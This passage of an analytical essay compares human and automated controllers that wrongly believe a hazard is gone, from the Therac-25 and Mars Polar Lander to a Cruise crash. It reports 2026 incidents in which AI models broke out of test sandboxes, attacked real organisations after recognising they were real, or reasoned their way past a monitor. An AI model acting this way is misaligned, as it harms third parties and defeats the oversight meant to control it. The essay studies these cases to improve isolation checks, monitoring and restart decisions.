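People who approve a restart can fairly say that the evidence is always incomplete. Ed Miller, an FDA official who worked on the Therac-25 case, pointed out in 1987 that the machines had run for thousands of hours without an accident. He thought testing was unlikely to reveal every error that depended on an operator acting at a precise moment. If regulators required proof that no fault remained, hospitals could never use such a machine again.

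Delaying a restart can also harm people. Even while the FDA wanted routine use of the Therac-25 to stop, it allowed hospitals to treat individual patients whose need outweighed the risk. Waymo says its cars have 92 per cent fewer crashes that injure pedestrians, and NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that independent analyses support the company's claim that its cars are safer than human drivers. Keeping robotaxis off the road could therefore put some people in more danger, although an average over all driving is weak evidence of how the cars behave beside a school bus.

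These three restarts also attract attention because trouble followed. Engineers often have to repair a machine without being sure what went wrong, and many of those repairs presumably succeed without anyone writing about them, so these cases cannot show how often such repairs fail.

The defence justifies restarting before everything is known, but it does not justify telling people that the hazard is gone. When the Therac-25 was about to return to routine use, Miller wrote that the FDA could not be certain anyone had found every software problem, but he was confident that the new safety features would prevent a catastrophe. Hospitals that read this would know that faults might remain and what was protecting their patients from them. In 1985 AECL had weaker evidence and no such safeguards, yet it made a much stronger claim. It told the staff at Yakima that the risk was negligible, so neither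 they nor their patients could weigh it.

Incomplete evidence is also a poor reason to drop a precaution that takes little time. AECL could have restarted in September 1985 with the same repair and the same uncertain diagnosis, and still asked operators to look at the turntable before each treatment. Those checks might have prevented the overdose at Yakima in 1987.

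## When the controller that misjudges is automated

The people who restarted the Therac-25 had weeks to ask for better evidence, but software that controls a process may have only a fraction of a second, and people may be unable to overrule it in time.

Process models differ greatly between kinds of software. On a Mars probe, the model was a handful of stored values that engineers had defined one by one. A robotaxi built its picture of the street partly with models trained on data. AI agents wrote out their understanding of their situation in ordinary language. In all three cases, an error in the process model had serious consequences.

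### A touchdown stored in memory

Mars Polar Lander began its descent on 3 December 1999, and nobody heard from it again. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission, set up a board to find out why. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) concludes that the software most probably shut down the engines while the lander was still 40 metres above the ground.

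The lander was meant to unfold its three legs while it hung from a parachute, then drop away and brake with its engines. A magnetic sensor in each leg would signal contact with the ground. The software then had to stop the engines within 50 milliseconds, or the lander might tip over. Until touchdown, the engines were needed to keep the lander from hitting the ground too fast.

Unfolding a leg could jolt its sensor into giving a brief false touchdown signal. The software was supposed to ignore the sensors until the lander had descended to 40 metres, by which time any such signal would have ended. But it started reading them much earlier, because engineers wanted to keep the processor's workload constant. If a sensor showed contact in two consecutive readings, a hundredth of a second apart, the software stored a touchdown for that leg and never cleared it.

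| Stage of the descent | Sensor reading | Stored touchdown | Engine shutdown allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the legs unfold | No contact | False | No |
| A leg unfolds and jolts its sensor | Contact | True | No |
| Rest of the parachute descent | No contact | True | No |
| 40 metres above the ground | No contact | True | Yes |

At 40 metres, the software also checked for faulty sensors and would ignore any that showed contact, since a sensor showing contact at that height had to be stuck. By then the jolted sensor was correctly showing no contact, so it passed the check. The software then shut down the engines based on the old value it had stored from that sensor. The lander would have been falling at about 13 metres a second and would have hit the ground a little over two seconds later at about 22 metres a second, instead of the planned 2.4.

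A signal from any one leg was enough to stop the engines. This protected the lander if a sensor failed to detect the ground, but it also meant that a false signal from any of the three legs could stop them. After the loss, engineers twice unfolded all three legs of a similar lander in Mars-like temperatures. The tests produced six false signals, and JPL found that three of them would have caused a shutdown. If each leg had an even chance of producing such a signal, the chance that at least one of the three did so would be 88 per cent. Six signals are a small sample, but the board also had results from other legs and thought a false touchdown was almost certain.

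The project team missed several opportunities to find the fault. A test on 16 June 1997 showed the false signals, but the team that reviewed the code two weeks later did not consider them, and the engineer responsible for the sensors was absent. The software's written requirements omitted the instruction not to use sensor data above a certain height, so nobody tested it. Engineers did test the software with a sensor stuck on, and it worked correctly, which gave them some confidence in the design.

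In June 1998 the team unfolded the legs with the landing software running, but the sensors were wired incorrectly and no signal got through. Technicians corrected the wiring and pushed up on the feet to confirm that the sensors now worked. They did not unfold the legs again, and only a repeat of that test could have revealed the fault in the software.

An engineer eventually found the fault by accident while testing the next lander. He pressed the simulated-touchdown button too early, let go, and was surprised when the engines later cut out. The fix was one line of code that cleared the stored value before each new reading.

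Nobody can confirm that this happened on Mars, because the lander sent no data during its descent. The project had left out that transmission to save money, on the grounds that it would not help the lander to land. The board could not rule out six other plausible causes. The ground tests are strong evidence that the software would have destroyed the lander if it had descended to 40 metres, but they cannot show whether it got that far.

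### A collision on the wrong side of the car

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. It then pulled forward with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. The engineering firm Exponent analysed the car's data in a report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator.

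After detecting a collision, the car's software used tracking data from just before the impact to work out where the car had been hit. The lidar, a set of laser scanners that measure distance, had a clear view only of the pedestrian's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact, although the front bumper had hit her.

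Because of that mistake, the car followed its rules for a side impact, which called for it to move to the outermost lane, away from traffic. After a frontal collision, it would have made an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the edge of the lane in the wrong place, so the software did not accept the position. According to Exponent, the car would probably have stayed where it was if the software had identified the impact correctly or the map had been accurate.

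Exponent found no evidence that any hardware had failed or that a software fault had contributed. A learned model predicted how people and vehicles would move, while designed rules linked each type of collision to a response. The rule for side impacts was sensible for a scrape with another car, but it was dangerous here because the software had misclassified the collision.

The car soon had evidence that this category was wrong. The pedestrian's feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not identify or track them. About two seconds after the car set off again, her trapped body made a wheel slip. Two seconds after that, a mismatch between the wheels' rotation made the car begin to stop, though it still had no record of the person underneath. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that without this response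 the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

A person who kept driving in these circumstances might be making a fixation error, but in the software, the camera images and the slipping wheel apparently did not feed into any process that could change the record of where the impact had been.

Koopman argues that the car should not have moved again without approval from Cruise's remote staff, since its recent data suggested that it had hit a pedestrian and lost track of her. The car paused for only about a twentieth of a second. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over by then. A stationary car can block traffic or cause another collision, but blocking a lane for a minute is much less harmful than moving a car that may have someone under it.

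Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on. That is a fair standard for a robotaxi, though human drivers do not always meet it; the driver who first hit the pedestrian fled the scene.

### AI agents told that they were in a simulation

The Cruise software had no adequate way to represent what had happened. AI agents built on language models can describe almost any situation, including the one they are in, but their reasoning can also lead them to abandon a correct description.

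In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment, Anthropic searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, which made up three incidents, a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

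The models were doing "capture the flag" exercises, in which they had to find a piece of information hidden on another machine. Anthropic had told them that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but it was connected to the internet. Such exercises often include realistic details, so a realistic target was not by itself a clear sign that anything was wrong. But each model came across stronger signs as the runs continued.

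| Model | Affected runs | What it recognised | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | The system it had reached was real | Continued every time |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Its next step would be wrong on the real internet | Decided that it was in a simulation after all, and continued |
| An internal research model | 1 | The system had no connection with the exercise | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

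Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but the rate at which models attack real systems when they can reach them cannot be calculated from these figures, because Anthropic did not say how many of the reviewed runs had a live connection.

Mythos 5 came closest to an ordinary misjudgement of a hazard. Early in the run, it correctly identified in its written reasoning what its plan would mean if the internet were real. It then dismissed that possibility because it did not recognise the certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for the identity of websites, and because the computers gave the year as 2026. It never reconsidered, and it interpreted later signs of real activity as part of the script.

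Both reasons were poor. A model learns from data collected before its release, so on the real internet it will encounter later dates and probably some unfamiliar names. These signs were roughly as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, so they should have left the model about as uncertain as before.

A stronger reason to believe that the environment was simulated was that Anthropic had said it was. Suppose a model starts with a 1 in 1,000 chance that a supposedly sealed test is open to the real internet, then sees a sign that is 100 times as likely in an open test as in a sealed one. By Bayes' rule, the chance rises to about 9 per cent, so a simulation is still more likely. But if attacking a real organisation is 100 times as bad as needlessly abandoning an exercise, the model should stop once the chance exceeds about 1 per cent. At 9 per cent, it should therefore stop even though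 it is probably in a simulation.

Opus 4.7 is harder to classify, because in all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real. In two runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise, and it may have continued because of this false belief about what it had permission to attack. Anthropic reports no such reasoning for the other two runs, although it says elsewhere in the same account that the model continued because it assumed the real system was part of the challenge. A model that has recognised that the target is real, and has no reason to think it is allowed to attack it, has disregarded the hazard rather than misjudged it.

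The research model did what Anthropic most wanted, but it had already compromised the system by the time it stopped. It was the newest of the three, and Anthropic cautiously suggests that more advanced models may respond better. The evidence for this is thin because each model faced a different exercise with different signs, which could explain the difference just as well. A fair test would put every model through the same exercise many times, with the same signs at the same points.

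### The staff made the same mistake

The models' false belief came from Anthropic, whose staff shared it. Neither the staff nor Irregular, the firm that provided the test environment, knew about the live connection. Anthropic attributes the connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies, while *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* (Nolan, 2026) attributes the misconfiguration to Irregular.

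Because the staff believed the environment was sealed, they also ran the models without the filters and monitoring that Anthropic normally uses to prevent misuse. They wanted to measure what the models could do, and leaving out these safeguards would have been reasonable if they had been right about the environment. But the environment was not sealed, and according to Anthropic, the safeguards would have blocked the models' behaviour.

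The company fits the definition of a controller that misjudges a remaining hazard more clearly than some of its models do. Its staff stopped all cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day they found the first suspicious records, which suggests they would not have run the tests the same way had they known about the connection.

The earliest incident dated from April, so about three months passed before anyone noticed. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not detected the activity either. Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher at Aikido Security, told Nolan he was encouraged that the company had reviewed its records and published the results, but concerned that the tests seemed to lack real-time monitoring.

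Nearly all of this comes from Anthropic, including the facts in Nolan's article. In July the company was discussing an outside review with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR would have access to all the records. About a month later the company was still planning the review.

noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* reports that a later assessment by Anthropic covers four incidents, one of them new, and contradicts the explanation the company gave in July. The article also describes the models' reasoning as biased. If so, a model may have concluded that it was in a simulation partly because that conclusion allowed it to finish the task. The July account, in which the models mostly acted on an understandable false belief, would then be too generous to them.

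### Reports of success and hazards that nobody asked about

A supervisor can also come to share an agent's false belief, because the agent's report may be all the supervisor has to go on after a repair. An agent is overconfident about its own success if it expects or claims to succeed more often than it does.

A supervisor can learn very little from an agent's report that a repair succeeded if agents also report success after most failures. Suppose agents attempt 100 repairs and 60 of them work. The agents report success after all 60, and also after 35 of the 40 failures. The supervisor should put the chance that the fault remains at 40 per cent before reading a report, and still at 37 per cent after reading that the repair succeeded. If the agents had claimed success after only 4 of the 40 failures, the same report would have reduced the chance to about 6 per cent.

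A researcher can measure overconfidence by asking an agent how likely it is that its work succeeded, then comparing the answers with the results of a test that the agent cannot alter. The Mythos 5 incident was a single run, so it cannot show how often agents are overconfident. It does show that an agent can write down the correct possibility, reject it on weak grounds and stop looking for evidence.

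An accurate report can also mislead if it is too narrow. A crew might ask an agent whether a hose is sound, and the agent might correctly say yes but leave out a reading that shows gas coming from a drain. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, tested for this kind of omission with 64 written descriptions of chest scans. Each mentioned a nodule (a small growth in the lung) and a life-threatening problem, such as a collapsed lung putting pressure on the heart.

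Shin gave the descriptions to four models. When he asked for all significant findings, they reported the dangerous one nearly every time. When he asked for a detailed assessment of the nodule, the rate fell to between 8 and 53 per cent, depending on the model. The models completed the requested assessment in 91 per cent of cases, so they would have scored well on a test of that task alone.

Shin also told the models to report only the nodule, and all four then omitted the danger every time. That is less surprising, because they were following an explicit order. The request for a detailed assessment did not forbid them to mention anything, and it is closer to how people use such tools.

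Larger and newer models were not reliably better. In a smaller test with 24 descriptions, GPT-5 never mentioned the danger when Shin narrowed the task, although he had to exclude many of its responses because they were empty. Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned it in at most 9 per cent of cases, but Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 83 to 96 per cent. Its rate was still 96 per cent when it was told not to mention other findings and that doing so would count as a failure.

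A supervisor who relied on these answers could easily form a false belief about the patient, although the omissions do not show that the models held one themselves. The experiment used constructed descriptions in place of real scans, and other language models judged the answers, so the rates may not carry over to hospitals. In a parallel set of driving scenarios, where the hazards were more conspicuous, the models omitted fewer of them.

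Shin then gave one small model's narrow reports to a second model, along with the original descriptions, and asked it to look for anything critical that was missing. The small model had omitted the danger all 24 times, and the second model caught the omission every time. With only 24 cases, the second model's true miss rate could still be as high as about 12 per cent. It also raised a false alert on 3 of 24 descriptions that contained no such danger. At that rate, if one report in 100 omitted something critical, there would be about 12 false alerts for every genuine one, and supervisors might learn to ignore the alerts.

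### Human and automated controllers side by side

People and automated controllers can both misjudge a hazard, but they differ in how the mistake arises and in what others can learn about it.

| | Human operator | Lander's software | Driving system | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States it can represent | Almost any, within the person's knowledge | A few stored values | Objects, paths and set types of collision | Almost any that it can put into words |
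| How it doubts | Notices a conflict or hears a colleague object | Runs the checks that engineers wrote | Runs checks on its sensors and movement | Reasons about its situation, sometimes badly |
| How fast it acts | Usually seconds or longer | Hundredths of a second | Fractions of a second | Varies, often over many steps |
| Whether an error repeats | Among people with the same training | In every lander with the same code | In every car with the same software | In many runs of the same model, though not always |
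| How others can inspect its belief | Ask, though people forget and hindsight distorts memory | Read the stored values, if it transmits them | Replay the recorded data | Read its reasoning, which may be incomplete |

A controller cannot act on a possibility that its model cannot represent. The lander's software could store "touchdown" or "no touchdown" for each leg, but had no value for a leg that had signalled earlier and had since stopped. Cruise's system estimated whether an impact was at the front, rear, left or right. According to Koopman, it did not allow for a pedestrian who had just been hit and had then disappeared from view.

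Language-model agents largely escape this limit, but a wider range of possible beliefs did not prevent the error. Mythos 5 described the situation correctly in its written reasoning, then reasoned its way to a false conclusion. In this respect it was less like the lander than like the Deepwater Horizon crew, who saw the pressure reading and explained it away. The error may also be harder to fix in a language model. One line of code cleared the lander's stored touchdown, but nobody can point to a line in a trained model that makes it too ready to believe a situation is simulated.

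Similarly, the lander's software did check its sensors for errors at 40 metres, but only in the one way that its designers had foreseen. A person at the controls might have wondered how the lander could have touched down while still hanging from its parachute. An engineer could have written that check into the software, but someone would have had to think of it beforehand.

Vehicles that run the same software can all make the same mistake, even if they make no more mistakes on average than human drivers. Suppose a confusing scene has a 1 in 100 chance of misleading each human driver, and there is also a 1 in 100 chance that a robotaxi's software always misreads it. If 100 human drivers meet the scene independently, on average one will make the mistake, and there is a 37 per cent chance that none will. If 100 robotaxis with the same software meet it, the average is also one, but there is a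 99 per cent chance that none will make the mistake and a 1 per cent chance that all of them will.

Agents do not fit this pattern exactly, because the same model can behave differently from run to run. Still, all four affected runs of Opus 4.7 took place in one exercise, and the model continued in every one, which is much weaker evidence than similar results from four independent agents would be.

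### Whether automated misjudgements are harder to catch

These differences suggest that an automated controller's misjudgment may be more dangerous than a person's, because others are less likely to correct it in time.

1. Automated controllers often act before a supervisor can intervene.
2. They look for contrary evidence only in ways that their design or training provides.
3. Copies of the same software tend to make the same mistake, so one copy is a poor check on another.
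4. Supervisors depend on the automation for much of their information, and they check it less as it proves reliable.
5. An automated controller's false belief is therefore more likely to cause harm before anyone corrects it.

The lander and the car left no time for a person to intervene. A radio signal from Mars takes minutes to arrive, and the lander would have hit the ground about two seconds after its engines stopped. The Cruise car moved again before any remote worker could have looked at it. Speed explains much less about the Claude models. Individual actions may have been too quick for a person to review, but nobody was watching the runs as they happened, and the incidents went unnoticed for about three months.

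The claim about contrary evidence fits the lander best. It is less convincing for agents, because the research model identified its target as real without being prompted to check. People also tend to look where they were trained to look, as the Three Mile Island crew did when they watched the water level.

Shared mistakes are a more serious problem, and they can occur without identical copies. The staff and the models at Anthropic shared one because the staff had written the false statement into the models' instructions, so neither could correct the other. noze also describes how the model's reasoning persuaded a monitor. A monitor that accepts an agent's explanation of its actions offers little protection if that explanation is wrong. To check the agent independently, it would need other information, such as a record of the connections leaving the test environment.

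The experiments on complacency support the claim about supervisors, but not yet for AI agents. The overall argument is therefore strong for fast systems where nobody can intervene, but weaker for slower systems that someone could watch but does not.

Unlike human operators, automation does not tire, so the lander's software could read three sensors 100 times a second for the whole descent without missing a reading. Such constant monitoring prevents lapses of attention like the unnoticed vibration reading at Kegworth, but it does not correct a wrong rule. The lander's software recorded a brief false signal from the leg sensors because it never missed a reading.

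Automated controllers can also keep full records. Anthropic began reviewing more than 141,000 runs on a Thursday and had identified all three incidents by the next day. Nobody could question that many people about their reasoning in that time, and human witnesses may forget, as at Kegworth, or die, as on the Deepwater Horizon.

Records help only if designers provide for them and someone checks them. The lander sent no records during its descent. The full video of the San Francisco crash was available at 2:14 a.m., less than five hours after the crash, but staff did not post it to the response team's channel until 6:28. The investigation Cruise commissioned found no sign that the company spoke to its remote contractors until weeks later, although one of them recalled seeing and hearing the bumps as the car moved.

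A third advantage is that engineers can repair every copy at once. When one driver learns from a crash, other drivers mostly do not, but a company can send a correction to its whole fleet within days. After the first accident, it can also withdraw every car with the same software before the mistake recurs. This partly offsets the danger of shared errors. However, any fault in the correction also reaches every car, and the correction may leave other causes of the same harm in place, as the repairs to the Therac-25 did.

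These advantages mostly take effect after the first failure, when they make it easier to find out what an automated controller had inferred and to prevent a repetition. That is an improvement over human operators if the first failure is minor. The advantages help much less if the first failure is severe, as it was for the pedestrian under the car, or as it is for a lander that has only one chance to land.

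## Checking that a hazard has gone

An automated controller's records are most useful after a failure. To prevent the first failure, somebody has to check whether a hazard is gone before acting as if it is. Maintenance crews and nuclear regulators have long had ways to do this, and AI companies adopted some of their own in the summer of 2026. Each method catches only some false beliefs.

### Locks, start buttons and voltage testers

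US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) standard 1910.147 covers people who service machines that could start up or release stored energy. The worker shuts the machine down, cuts off its energy with a device such as a breaker or valve, and locks that device. A push button does not count as such a device because it only signals the machine's controls. The worker then releases or restrains any energy left inside, such as pressure or a raised weight, and must check that the machine is isolated before starting work. In OSHA's sample procedure, the worker does this by making sure nobody is in danger, trying to start the machine with its normal controls, and then returning the controls to off.

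Trying to start the machine checks whether the locked device is actually cutting off the energy. A lock holds a valve in whatever position it is in, and at Gallup in 2004 the operator had locked a valve that was open. Pressing a start button would not have revealed the mistake, because the hazard was flammable liquid in a pipe. Even with a motor, a failed start does not prove that the lock has cut off the power, since the motor may not be running because a fuse has blown or a timer has not run out.

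Tests can also be dangerous. Leveson and Thomas describe a Navy pilot who tried to fire a dummy missile at the aircraft in front as part of a planned test. An antenna was in the dummy's way, so the software instead fired a live missile that was in a better position.

*The safe isolation of plant and equipment* (HSG253), published by Britain's Health and Safety Executive in 2006, distinguishes between pipe and vessel isolations that a crew can prove and those it cannot. The most secure method is to separate the pipe physically, for instance by removing a section or bolting in a solid plate. The next best is to close two valves that have a small drain, called a bleed, between them. The crew opens the bleed, and fluid comes out if the first valve is leaking. A single closed valve without a bleed cannot be tested this way. The crew can rely on a dry bleed only if they know that it is not plugged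 with dirt.

Electricians face the same problem when they check that a cable is dead. A voltage tester with a flat battery shows no voltage even on a live cable, so the electrician tries the tester on a known live source, tests the cable, and then tries the known source again. The first trial catches a tester that was already broken, and the second catches one that failed in between. US rules require both trials for circuits above 600 volts. The trials do not protect an electrician who tests the wrong cable. They also do not stop a colleague from restoring the power later, so electricians use a lock to keep it off.

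A hazard can also return during the work. If energy could build up again to a dangerous level, OSHA requires workers to keep verifying the isolation until the job is finished or that can no longer happen.

The reasoning behind such rules is stronger than the evidence that they save lives. OSHA estimates that compliance with its standard prevents about 120 deaths a year. Maria Bulzacchelli and colleagues (2007) looked for this effect in American manufacturing between 1980 and 2001. Deaths involving machinery fell after the rule took effect in 1990, but after allowing for economic and demographic changes, the researchers found no evidence that the rule was responsible. They suggest that some employers already used locks and others ignored the rule. If so, a written rule may not change what crews do, and the study does not show how well the checks work when crews carry them out.

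### Measuring the hazardous state

After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required control rooms to have a positive indication of whether relief valves were open. The signal had to come from a reliable detector of the valve's position or of flow in its discharge pipe, so a lamp that showed only the command to close was not enough.

A position detector may show a valve as closed while a worn seal lets steam through. A flow detector would respond to the steam if enough of it escaped, but it might not show which of several valves was leaking.

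The NRC also required instruments that would show unambiguously when the core was not getting enough cooling, including meters that show how close the water is to boiling. These instruments should reveal inadequate cooling however the water is escaping, so they cover more accidents than the valve indicator, which reveals only one way for water to escape.

Nobody could repeat the accident with better instruments to test these changes, so the case for them rests on the President's Commission's finding that either piece of information would have been enough to save the core. Direct measurement still fails if the instrument loses power, as the valve lamps did at Fukushima in 2011, or if people do not act on the reading.

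### A second diagnosis

The NRC also made plants provide a shift technical advisor, a person with a degree or equivalent in science or engineering and training in how the plant behaves during accidents. The advisor had to be able to reach the control room within ten minutes. At Three Mile Island, an advisor who took ten minutes to arrive would have been too late to stop the crew from cutting back the emergency pumps, but would have had about two hours to question the decision before the water fell below the top of the core.

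Some experimental evidence suggests that crews need outside help to notice when they have misjudged the state of the plant. James Reason, in *Human Error* (1990), recounts a study by David Woods of 99 simulated emergencies handled by 23 experienced nuclear crews. The crews noticed about half of their mistakes in carrying out actions, but none of their mistakes about the state of the plant until someone outside the crew pointed them out. The study does not show how often an adviser on a real shift would provide that help.

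An adviser who reads the same misleading gauges as the crew may reach the same wrong conclusion. Colleagues can also sway an adviser by giving their conclusion first, as happened to a BP engineer in Houston before the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010. An adviser would do better to look at the instruments before hearing the crew's explanation.

Since 1985 the NRC has allowed one person to serve as both adviser and senior operator. This gives someone with engineering knowledge the authority to act, and it requires one fewer person. But someone who has been directing the crew is less likely to notice the crew's mistakes.

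### Training and displays

In the experiments by Skitka and by Bahner and colleagues, preparing people for an aid's failures made them better at catching either its wrong advice or its missed alarms, but not both. Training therefore needs to include both kinds of failure.

Periods of manual control can restore some attention. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had people supervise an automated engine monitor while they steered and managed fuel in a simulator. All the participants detected few of the automation's failures in the first 40 minutes. Some then did the engine task by hand for ten minutes, and they detected significantly more failures once the automation took over again. The experiment continued for only another 40 minutes, so it cannot show how often an operator in a real plant would need to repeat the exercise.

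Some systems change how much they automate according to conditions, such as the operator's workload. O'Hara and Higgins (2020), in *Adaptive Automation*, reviewed research on such systems for the NRC and found that they generally improved performance and helped operators understand what the automation was doing. They also helped operators recognise failures and recover, but there was little research on this. Designers had few guidelines to follow. The timing of these changes also matters, because a system that hands a task back during an emergency adds work when the operator is least able to take it on.

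A display can also show how uncertain the automation is. Tove Helldin and colleagues (2013) tested this with 59 people in a driving simulator. Drivers who could see a rating of the car's confidence in its own ability took control faster when they needed to, even though they spent more time looking away from the road. They were using the display to decide when to pay attention. That works only if the rating drops before the car fails. The software that probably caused the loss of the Mars Polar Lander in 1999 stored touchdown only as true or false, so it had no measure of uncertainty to display.

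### One control action in STPA

STPA, the hazard analysis method developed by Leveson and colleagues, can help engineers find such gaps before they build anything. Leveson and Thomas recommend starting at the concept stage, because later changes cost more. For example, engineers can apply the method to the single control action of running the extraction fan in a pump room where gas may collect. The hazard is gas in the room while people are inside.

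The analyst first asks how the action could be unsafe. Gas builds up if nobody runs the fan, and a badly placed outlet could blow gas into an occupied corridor. The fan might start only after people have gone in. Or the supervisor might stop it too soon, wrongly believing that the gas has gone.

That last case leads to the design rule that the fan must keep running until the room is safe without it. The analyst then looks for reasons the supervisor might get this wrong.

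| Why the supervisor thinks the gas has gone | Question about feedback | Possible requirement |
|---|---|---|
| A message says that the crew has repaired the leak | Does the signal report the gas or the repair? | Measure the gas before stopping the fan |
| The detector is next to the fresh-air inlet | Does it measure where gas collects? | Put detectors in low points and corners |
| The detector has lost power and shows zero | Can the supervisor tell zero from no reading? | Show a fault when the signal stops |
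| The reading is an hour old | How quickly could gas return? | Show the time and reject old readings |
| The fan is removing gas as fast as it leaks in | Would the reading stay at zero without the fan? | Try it with the fan off and the room empty |

The last row distinguishes a hazard that has gone from one that a safeguard is holding back. Even a perfectly accurate gas detector could not be used to distinguish the two while the fan was running. The trial needs its own precautions, such as removing anything that could ignite the gas and having the fan restart automatically.

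The analyst should also ask whether the event that creates the hazard could disable the safeguard. Leveson and Thomas give an example from 2013, when two aircraft batteries malfunctioned within two weeks, although their manufacturer had expected a cell to vent only once in 10 million flight hours. Valves were meant to help direct smoke out of the aircraft, but the battery malfunction caused the unit that powered them to shut down.

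The same questions apply if a program controls the fan. A stored value then takes the place of the supervisor's belief, and the analyst asks what sets that value, what clears it and how old it is allowed to get.

The evidence for STPA comes mainly from its developers. Leveson and Thomas report that in some comparisons the analysts did not know the system had already had an accident, and only those using STPA found the cause. That is a better test than explaining a known accident, because the analysts cannot rely on hindsight. But STPA does not guarantee that anyone will think of the fifth row in the table, and it does not estimate how likely each row is. A large plant may have hundreds of control actions, so someone still has to decide which answers to pursue first.

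### Conditions for a restart

People who choose the standard of success after seeing the result can persuade themselves that a failed test was a success, as the crew of the Deepwater Horizon did. Writing down the standard before the repair is safer. For the pump room, a manager might require every detector to stay below a stated level for 48 hours with the fan off, and decide beforehand what the crew will do if one does not. This would make a failed test much harder to explain away, though the standard itself could still be badly chosen.

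Someone other than the repairer should then do the test, because the repairer tends to test only for the fault the repair was meant to fix. AECL's engineers did this with the Therac-25's switches in 1985 and left other possible causes of an overdose in place. OSHA applies a version of this principle to lockout by requiring employers to have each procedure inspected at least once a year by someone who does not normally use it.

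Finally, people should keep trying to defeat the safeguard after the restart. A limited number of failed attempts is weaker evidence than it sounds. If 300 independent attempts to escape from a test environment all fail, the success rate could still plausibly be as high as 1 in 100. At that rate, 10,000 later attempts would produce about 100 escapes. Copies of one AI model may also all overlook the same route, so their attempts are not fully independent.

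A safety case brings this evidence together. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The argument has to connect the evidence to the claim, so a reader should be able to see if a company has shown only that one fault is gone but claims the whole system is safe.

### What OpenAI changed

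OpenAI's restarts in 2026 relied on progressively harder tests. Before July it had paused internal use of a long-running model that kept finding ways around its restrictions. In one case the model spent an hour looking for a hole in its sandbox, the isolated environment it ran in, to post results to a public website. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI added new safeguards and replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and staff judged the missed ones to be of low severity.

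Replaying known failures is a good way to show that a repair has fixed them, but a poor way to find new ones. On 20 July, OpenAI also said it had seen no serious circumvention in the weeks since it restored access. That same day, it linked its own agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. The statement was about internal use and the break-in came from cybersecurity tests, so the two do not conflict. But agents in the tests had been reaching the internet for 12 days before OpenAI realised what they had done, so an absence of known escapes was weak evidence without good monitoring.

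OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that after the break-in, the company stopped its most capable models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research systems, then decided task by task what could resume. Under a new rule for serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false. After an alert in June, by contrast, on-call staff had advised that the evaluation could continue.

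OpenAI also plans to specify who may approve restoring a system after an incident. It says its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, a claim based on replayed evidence from an incident the company already understood.

In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI had only started to introduce some of its new controls in August, so this was not a clean test of them. The company paused training again, and this time it had teams of AI agents attack the repaired environment before training restarted on 1 October. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* says the agents' findings included escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication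 between isolated tasks.

These attacks gave OpenAI much better grounds for restarting than it had in July, when it rebuilt a server and resumed testing the next day. They exposed faults that nobody had known about, and the company fixed them before restarting. In a statement quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, OpenAI said it had found no easy way onto the internet that would also have escaped its monitoring. That conclusion was carefully limited and does not rule out a difficult route, or one that would have set off an alarm.

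OpenAI now says companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) on a frontier model. But OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats full safety cases as an aspiration and says they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

### What Anthropic changed

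Anthropic's models had reached the internet through a connection that staff and their testing partner wrongly believed was closed. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) therefore recommends checks similar to an electrician's test that a circuit is dead. Partners who run cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards should verify the isolation before every evaluation. Beforehand, they should have the model try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. They should also confirm that the task can be solved, because models tend to look for other routes when a task can't be solved.

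The company also changed how it wants partners to word their instructions. Telling a model "You do not have internet access" misinforms it if someone has left a connection open, while "You should not access the internet" is a valid instruction either way.

Instructions alone do not reliably stop some models. In a separate test in July, Mythos 5 attacked a real software project on GitHub. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found the model continued even when told that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. Opus 4.7 responded better, going ahead much less often when Anthropic (2026) reran parts of its incident with clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

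Anthropic therefore added a live monitor that blocks an attempted escape, ends the task and alerts a person. The company says this monitor reliably catches the behaviour seen in its incidents, but it built the monitor after studying them. An older type of monitor, which reviews records afterwards, flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions because the model's written reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the actions, the same monitor flagged about 50 per cent.

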